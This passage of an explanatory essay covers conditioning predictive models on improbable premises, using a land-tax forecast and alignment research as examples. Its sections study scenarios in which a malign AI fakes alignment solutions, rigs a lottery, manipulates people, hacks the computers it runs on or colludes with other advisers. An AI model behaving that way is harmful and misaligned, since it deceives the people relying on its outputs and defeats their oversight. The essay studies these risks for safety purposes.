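The proofs assume that every predictor has the true probabilities. Hudson also tested the method in a small simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes. Without competition, a model became better at predicting the results of whichever action the decision-maker took, but its accuracy over all actions fell sharply after some early progress. The benefit to the decision-maker levelled off at the same time. Models that competed improved on both measures of accuracy, and the benefit kept rising. Hudson wants to repeat the test with real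 data and extend the proofs to predictors that have different information. In the simulation, dishonesty did not return when predictors had different information. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, 2026) includes joint scoring in a review of ways to reward AI advisers, but still lists the influence of advice on decisions and collusion between advisers as remaining problems.

### An honest forecast of −11 per cent

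None of these scoring rules removes selection bias by itself. If asked about a land tax adopted within a month, two honest predictors would both forecast growth of −11 per cent. That is the true average among adopters, so it earns the best expected score if a country adopts the tax. A predictor that answered 11.8 per cent, the figure the minister needs, would lose to its rival.

The bias goes away if adoption depends only on the forecasts and a random draw, because adoption then gives the predictors no new information about the country. The rule that Chen and colleagues require can satisfy this condition, since the decision-maker uses the forecasts to set each option's probability and then draws one at random. The same lottery lets the scorer test every forecast and stops adoption from depending on its usual reasons. Two competing predictors can remove that dependence without a lottery, but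 only if the minister follows their forecasts.

### Draws that nobody carries out

A lottery that includes every option could select a terrible one. Hudson notes that people often can't commit to carrying out a sufficiently bad option. For example, a government would probably draw again if the lottery selected abolishing its police force. Hudson also notes that people may not know the exact probabilities that the scoring rule requires.

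If the model expects governments to break their promise to follow the draw, selection bias can return even when the question says the policy was chosen by lot. In the land-tax example, suppose only one in a hundred ordinary governments carries out the result, while governments in the three unusual states always do, perhaps because nobody there can stop them. After a draw for the land tax, 53 per cent of the countries that adopt it are in one of the unusual states. The forecast with the tax is 3.4 per cent, so the tax appears to lower growth by 6.4 points. If half of the ordinary governments keep their promise, the apparent effect is +1.8 points, so moderate unreliability adds little bias.

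The minister can work around broken promises by asking only about the draw. Forecast growth is then 0.042 points higher after a draw for the land tax than after a draw against it, because only 2.1 per cent of draws for the tax lead to it. Dividing 0.042 by 0.021 recovers the true effect of 2 points. Economists call this calculation *instrumental variables* and use it when some people don't accept the treatment that a lottery assigns them. But an error of a tenth of a point in one of the two growth forecasts would change the answer by almost 5 points.

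Rare draws also give a model very little to learn from. Hudson observes that arbitrarily small probabilities require arbitrarily large amounts of training data. If 200 countries each held the lottery once a year with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a land tax, one country would draw the tax every five years on average. With a chance of one in a million, it would take 5,000 years. The scoring rule would then multiply the score for that one case by a million, so the model's training would depend heavily on the outcome in a single country.

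This is a serious limit for a system that learns only from draws, such as the counterfactual oracle. It matters less for a predictive model that has already learned about taxes from other sources and can work out what would follow a draw it has never seen. But the minister would have to trust that reasoning without a test.

### A rigged lottery

The remaining danger is that the model might not treat the lottery as random. Hubinger and colleagues concede that observations can't guarantee a truly random number. The model might infer that a deceptive AI had hacked the generator, or had tricked people into thinking they were using a random one. Naming the draw in the question doesn't help in this case, because the tampering would explain both the draw and the tax.

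Suspected tampering creates another probability floor. If the model assigns a probability of 1 in 100,000 to an AI or manipulator having rigged the lottery in favour of the land tax, the forecast depends on how likely an honest draw is to select that tax.

| Chance of an honest draw for the tax | Probability of rigging, given the draw | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.1% | +1.95 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | +1.5 |
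| 1 in 1,000,000 | 91% | −43 |

With the rarest draw, the answer is worse than the original −21, because the model now almost always infers an AI or manipulator instead of a mixture of states that includes ordinary politics.

Like other improbable premises, a lucky number may raise the probability the model assigns to being in a simulation. Hubinger and colleagues add that people in the predicted world might suspect a simulation too and behave differently. The prediction would then be a poor guide to what people would do in the real world, where they wouldn't have seen the lucky number.

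Another difficulty with ignoring a forecast is that other predictors may exist. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn users not to put the same question to a second oracle after the first one's answer is erased, because the first would then predict a world in which people read the second one's answer. Hubinger and colleagues extend the worry to models that predict one another's outputs without being asked to. They are generally pessimistic about premises in which people ignore a model, and more hopeful about premises in which no powerful AI exists. A lottery for a land tax avoids some of this difficulty, since the draw only has to choose the tax and people can read any forecasts they like. But if those forecasts change how people respond to the tax, the model still has to predict its own influence.

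A minister worried about rigging can raise the chance of drawing the policy, but this also raises the risk of having to carry it out. A 1 in 100 chance nearly eliminates the bias in the table, but it also means a 1 per cent chance of replacing the income tax within a month. A government might accept that risk for a tax that economists expect to do some good, but it would be reckless to accept it for a policy that could ruin the country.

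## Making the premise less improbable

A minister who doesn't want to leave the country's main tax to chance can instead ask about something that ordinary politics produces more often, which should improve the answer. The one-month forecast went wrong because ordinary politics almost never replaces an income tax that fast, while a junta or a manipulator occasionally might. Developers can also change the model's probabilities by choosing its training text.

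### More time and smaller steps

The easiest change is a longer deadline. In the worked example, allowing ten years instead of one month moved the land tax's apparent effect from −21 points to +1.8, close to the true +2. But the minister then learns nothing about the harm from a sudden change, such as panic among investors.

A longer deadline also gives strange explanations more time to develop. This matters most for AI, since Hubinger and colleagues expect future AIs to be more powerful than present ones. The next table uses invented numbers to show the effect for a solution to AI alignment. It assumes that a malign AI would always publish a fake solution.

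| Time allowed | Chance that people solve it and no malign AI exists | Chance that a malign AI exists by then | Probability that the solution is a fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 99% |
| 5 years | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 91% |
| 20 years | 1 in 10 | 3 in 10 | 75% |

If the premise allows twenty years for a solution, humans are a hundred thousand times more likely to produce one, but three in four predicted solutions still come from a malign AI.

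The minister could also ask about moving only a twentieth of the tax burden from income to land, then multiply the answer by 20. Suppose this smaller shift would add 0.1 points to growth, and that its chance of happening this month is 1 in 1,000 in ordinary politics and twice that in each of the other three states. The selection bias is then −0.176 points, about the same as for the ten-year question. That is still larger in size than the effect, so the small shift seems to lower growth by 0.076 points, and the full shift by 1.5. A smaller step helps only if it shrinks the bias by a larger factor than it shrinks the effect.

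For research, Hubinger and colleagues suggest listing premises from most to least likely, trying them in that order, and stopping when the answers no longer improve. Asking a weak model for a full solution to alignment won't produce better work than a more modest request, but it still makes the model more likely to predict an AI author. They also suggest asking the model which premises to use, because people are more likely to make progress on that question than on alignment as a whole. The predicted researchers might reply that they know of no safe premise, and careful developers could have used up their lead over competitors by then. If no human society could produce what the user requests, the model will predict an AI author however the request is worded.

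### Giving an ordinary reason

The minister could keep the one-month deadline and add an explanation, for example that a commission had recommended the land tax for years and both main parties supported it. Whether this helps depends on how often the same background would accompany a coup or a takeover:

new odds of ordinary politics = old odds × P(reason | ordinary adoption) / P(reason | unusual adoption).

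Some ordinary adoptions don't follow a commission, so adding a commission to the premise makes the ordinary route less probable too. The added detail improves the odds of the ordinary route over the unusual ones only if it reduces the probability of the unusual routes by a larger factor.

Suppose half of the adoptions of the policy in ordinary politics have this background, compared with 1 in 20 in a crisis and 1 in 200 after a coup. An AI or human manipulator in control of the government could stage a commission and get both parties to agree, so the forecast depends on how often a manipulator would do that.

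| Chance that an AI or manipulator stages the background | Posterior probability of ordinary politics | Posterior probability of an AI or manipulator | Predicted growth with the tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 88% | 2% | +9.3% |
| 1 in 10 | 76% | 15% | +2.8% |
| Certain | 32% | 64% | −20.8% |

The minister needs +11.8, and the forecast without a stated reason was −11. In the first row, stating the reason removes most of the error. In the last row, it makes the forecast much worse, because it excludes half of the ordinary adopters but none of the countries under an AI or manipulator. Stating the reason makes the forecast worse once the chance of staging exceeds about 44 per cent.

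Stating a reason should usually help with a tax, since an AI has little motive to fake a commission just for one minister's question, but it may do harm with an alignment paper. Suppose a prompt contains ten independent details, each true of half of all genuine papers, and a malign AI would supply all ten. Together, the details multiply the odds of a malign author by about a thousand.

The reason given for the policy also has to be one that could apply in the country in question. If the prompt invents a commission to explain the tax, the model makes a forecast for a country whose parties support the tax, which is of little use to a minister in a country where they don't.

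The closest experiments are on inoculation prompting, where giving a reason for bad behavior changed what models learned from it. But those experiments concerned training, and there seems to be no published test of whether giving a reason corrects a policy forecast.

### Changing the rest of the world

A user who wants research by human authors can add a premise that makes powerful AI less likely. Hubinger and colleagues suggest a natural disaster that destroys chip factories, a supply chain breakdown, a steep rise in the price of computing, a catastrophic solar flare, or an *AI winter*, a long period of little progress and funding. Their most extreme suggestion is a nuclear war that sets civilisation back but leaves enough alignment researchers alive to continue the work for a long time. The event must slow AI down and the model must assign it a high enough probability, but it doesn't have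 to be desirable.

An earlier post, *Conditioning Generative Models with Restrictions*, describes a world that strictly bans machine learning, where researchers have thousands of years to develop an alignment scheme that a machine can verify. With a perfect model, the ban would keep malign superintelligences out. The post then considers what changes if users can't rely on premises so unlike the real world.

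To see the trade-off, suppose that a user wants twenty years of research, that there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that a malign AI already exists, and that such an AI would fake any premise. If none exists yet, there is a 30 per cent chance that one appears within the twenty years. An AI winter reduces that chance to 2 per cent, and a nuclear war reduces it to 0.1 per cent.

| Added premise | Model's probability of the premise without a malign AI | Malign AI already exists | Malign AI appears later | Total |
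|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.01% | 30% | 30% |
| AI winter | 1 in 20 | 0.2% | 2% | 2.2% |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 100 | 1% | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 100,000 | 91% | under 0.1% | 91% |

The last two rows differ only in the probability the model assigns to a nuclear war. The user may put the chance at 1 in 100 in both cases, but the model computes its prediction from its own probabilities.

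Another kind of premise leaves AI in the predicted world but makes it more likely to be aligned. For example, the user might specify that all the major laboratories build their systems by whole brain emulation, which means copying a human brain in software. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who knows a safe method could just use it, but they reply that a premise can include conditions the real world lacks, such as better coordination between laboratories or more thorough testing.

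The user could also supply an announcement that some technique works, with only a superficial description of the technique. Suppose such an announcement is ten times as likely if the technique works as if it doesn't. If the model gives the technique a 30 per cent chance of working, the announcement raises this to 81 per cent. If the model gives it 1 chance in 10,000, the announcement raises this only to 0.1 per cent, so a mistake or a deception remains the far likelier explanation. Hubinger and colleagues think that relying mainly on such premises would require a much better idea of how to align powerful AI than anyone has. They consider these premises more useful as a backstop, in case the model predicts an AI despite the user's efforts.

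They defend these premises by argument, without experiments. Even if the premises work, they would help the minister little. Completely ruling out an AI or manipulator in the one-month example would still leave a forecast of −4.3 per cent, because of the crises and coups. A nuclear war would also affect growth far more than any tax would.

### Many questions in parallel

A short forecast period leaves less time for a malign AI to appear, but also less time for research. Feeding the results of one run into the prompt for the next doesn't solve this problem, because each added result makes the ordinary explanation less likely, as with the three advances that appeared overnight.

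Hubinger and colleagues therefore suggest dividing a project into parts and asking about each one separately, so that every question has a fairly likely premise. Suppose a project has fifty parts, and people have a 1 in 10 chance of completing each part in the time allowed. With the usual prior of 1 in 10,000 for a malign AI that would fake the result, each answer has a 0.1 per cent chance of coming from such an AI. Fifty independent answers have about a 5 per cent chance of including at least one from a malign AI. If the user instead asked for the whole project at once, and people had a one in a million chance of completing it, the chance that a malign AI wrote the answer would be 99 per cent.

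If runs are independent and each has a probability p of leading to a strange world, n runs lead to n × p strange worlds on average. A user can therefore expect one strange world in about 1/p runs, which is 1,000 runs in this example. That many runs is unsafe, because the chance of at least one strange world is about 63 per cent, as it was for a hundred documents with a 1 per cent risk each. A user who accepts a total risk of 1 per cent can make only about 0.01/p runs, which is ten here.

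The main drawback of asking questions in parallel is that it rules out long chains of work in which each result builds on the last. This excludes most versions of *factored cognition*, a family of methods that break a problem into smaller ones and pass the answers along. Someone also has to find a good way to divide the project, although the user could ask the model for that too.

Hubinger and colleagues mention running similar questions several times and taking the majority answer. If each run has a 10 per cent chance of a strange world, a majority of five independent runs will be strange less than 1 per cent of the time. This assumes that a single strange output does no harm before the vote, but the predicted AI might, for instance, try to hack the computers the model runs on.

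Voting also favours the explanation that was already most likely. In the one-month land-tax example, each run has an 80 per cent chance of predicting a country in crisis, after a coup, or under an AI or manipulator. With five runs, the majority would predict such a country 94 per cent of the time.

### Training only on old text

Developers can lower the prior probability that a model assigns to a malign AI by training the model only on text from before a certain date. The model then assigns the probability that seemed reasonable at that date, when powerful AI may have been much further away. Hubinger and colleagues note that developers then have to give up recent data, and users have to confine their questions to the period between the cutoff and the present.

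Training on recent text and then asking about an earlier year would avoid both drawbacks but create another. If the premise is a nuclear war in 2020 and the training text runs to 2022, that text includes two years of newspapers with no such war in them. The model may then assign a high probability to the premise being fiction, or to a deceptive AI having manipulated the record. Even for a model trained only on old text, its own existence is evidence about later events. If the model takes this into account, it may predict that somebody builds it whatever the premise is.

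Several groups have trained past-only models since 2025, mainly to study history or to test forecasts without hindsight. In *History LLMs*, Göttlich, Loibner and Voth argue that prompting a modern model can't replace this training. They compare such a model to a historian of the 1938 Munich Agreement, who cannot forget the war that followed. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) also reports that telling a modern model to act as if its training had ended earlier doesn't reliably remove later knowledge. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which presents a classical Chinese model with an 1840 cutoff, cites an argument that fine-tuning doesn't remove it either.

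The table lists three of the larger past-only projects. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are words or pieces of words.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens of training text | End of training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranke-4B | 4 billion | 80 billion | several versions, 1913 to 1946 |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 54 billion | 1913 |
| talkie | 13 billion | 260 billion | 1930 |

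In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) compare their model, talkie, with one of the same design trained on modern web text using the same amount of computation. The two perform similarly on core language understanding and numeracy, but talkie does worse on average. Leaving out questions that would make no sense in 1930 roughly halves the gap. After seeing some examples, talkie can write very short programs in Python, a modern programming language. In one, it reversed a cipher by changing a plus sign to a minus.

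In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) tested several of these models, including their own TypewriterLM. On easy school science questions, talkie scored 56 per cent and TypewriterLM 43 per cent. Qwen3-4B, a modern model less than a third of talkie's size, scored 77 per cent. When they asked about historical events from before each model's cutoff, the conversational version of talkie gave the right year and correct details for 35 per cent of the events, and the best version of TypewriterLM did so for 6 per cent.

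The cutoffs mostly hold. In the same test, no model correctly dated and described more than 0.1 per cent of events after its cutoff, or correctly described more than 0.9 per cent regardless of the year. But Levine and colleagues found that talkie had some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany, and an earlier version clearly had information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency. TypewriterLM produced an answer about the American Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced this to a publication that began before 1913 and ran for decades, because their filter had dated all of it by its first year. They expect such leaks to become a bigger problem as models grow.

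These models also show how far a model's probabilities can differ from its user's. Levine and colleagues measured how surprising nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events were to talkie. Events after 1930 were more surprising, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, although a modern user would consider all of them certain. An old cutoff therefore lowers the probability that a model gives to a malign AI, but also to much of the modern world. A premise that mentions the internet could be less probable to talkie than a land tax.

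A minister would need a much later cutoff. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) mentions ChronoGPT, a series of models with one version for each year from 1999 to 2024. According to Luo and colleagues, the largest models in families of this kind have only 4 billion parameters. But a past-only model would still predict crises and coups, which were common long before anyone worried about AI.

Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect more than a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Alignment research would need a far more capable model, one that could predict years of original research. Hubinger and colleagues suggest building large datasets from text that exists now, so that developers can still use them when most new text comes from AI.

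### Editing the training text

Developers could keep recent text in the training data and remove only what AI systems wrote. The data would then contain much writing about AI but none by AI, so the model might learn to predict only human authors. Hubinger and colleagues describe such a model as having learned a camera that doesn't record AI outputs. This approach could fail if even a little AI text gets through, because the rule that authors are always human would no longer fit the data. Nobody can yet control which rule a model learns from filtered data. Even if the filtering works and the model learns the intended rule, a malign AI could persuade people to write what it wants.

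The past-only projects suggest that the filtering would be hard. Most books carry a date, yet later material still got past the filters, and AI text often has no label. AI influence can also return in later training, even if the initial data is clean. Levine and colleagues used Claude, a modern chatbot, to judge talkie's replies in later training, and afterward a smaller version of talkie answered in lists like those on modern websites. Luo and colleagues avoided some of this by building TypewriterLM's example replies only from words in the old source texts, plus a short list of common function words.

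Removing AI text from the training data would barely improve the land-tax forecast, because human journalists write about coups. Removing text that makes the tax seem implausible, an option Hubinger and colleagues also mention, could help more. If this raised the chance of adoption in ordinary politics to 1 in 10,000, the apparent effect would be +1.1, as in the worked example. But the developers would have to retrain the model for each policy, and it would learn a false picture of politics, which could affect the forecast.

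### Asking for the probability first

Before requesting the forecast, the easiest precaution is for the minister to ask the model how likely the country is to adopt the policy. The minister then asks how likely each possible reason for adopting it is, with and without the adoption. If the answers are bad enough, the minister does not use the forecast. The next table applies this check to four policies from the worked examples.

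| Policy | Probability of adoption | Reason whose probability rises most | Selection bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land tax within a month | 5 in a million | Coup, from 0.1% to 40% | −22.9 |
| Land tax within ten years | 1 in 100 | Crisis, from 1% to 2% | −0.2 |
| Land tax, equally unlikely in every state | 1 in a billion | None | 0 |
| Daily tax from bank records | 1.8 in 10,000 | Competent government, from 10% to 50% | +4 |

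A minister who rejected every policy with less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of adoption would correctly reject the one-month land tax. But the same rule would reject the one-in-a-billion tax, whose forecast has no bias, and accept the tax on bank records, which seems to help growth but harms it. The minister would do better to look for any reason for the policy that becomes much more likely if it is adopted, even a reassuring one such as a competent government, and ask whether that reason would affect growth by itself.

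The limit depends on how much error the minister can accept. To keep the bias in the one-month example to half a point or less, the three unusual states must have a combined posterior probability of at most 2.4 per cent. That would require ordinary politics to have about a 1 in 6,000 chance of producing the tax, instead of one in a million.

A minister who asks the model for likely reasons for the policy, instead of holding a fixed list of reasons constant, may learn of one that nobody had considered, such as a hidden public debt. Short numerical answers also leave little room for manipulation.

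The check fails if the model's stated probabilities aren't the ones behind its forecast. A chatbot may give the odds that a cautious political scientist would give, then forecast growth as though the tax were an economics exercise. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, the study of possible and impossible events, also gives reason to doubt that models can reliably rank very unlikely events. The minister can still check whether the model's answers are consistent. If it puts the chance of adoption at 5 in a million and attributes 20 per cent of that to ordinary politics, it should put the chance of adoption through ordinary politics at about 1 in a million. If it gives 1 in 1,000 when asked for that figure directly, its answers are inconsistent and the minister should not trust its forecast.

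Refusing to ask also has drawbacks, particularly for alignment research. In 2022, james.lucassen and evhub judged that the risk of a manipulative prediction was very low at the time. They argued that people should accept more of the unlikely dangers to reduce the likely ones, such as running out of time. A laboratory that follows this advice might use a looser limit than a minister who can wait. The minister who rejects the one-month question can ask about the ten-year tax instead, and separately ask what a hurried change would cost.
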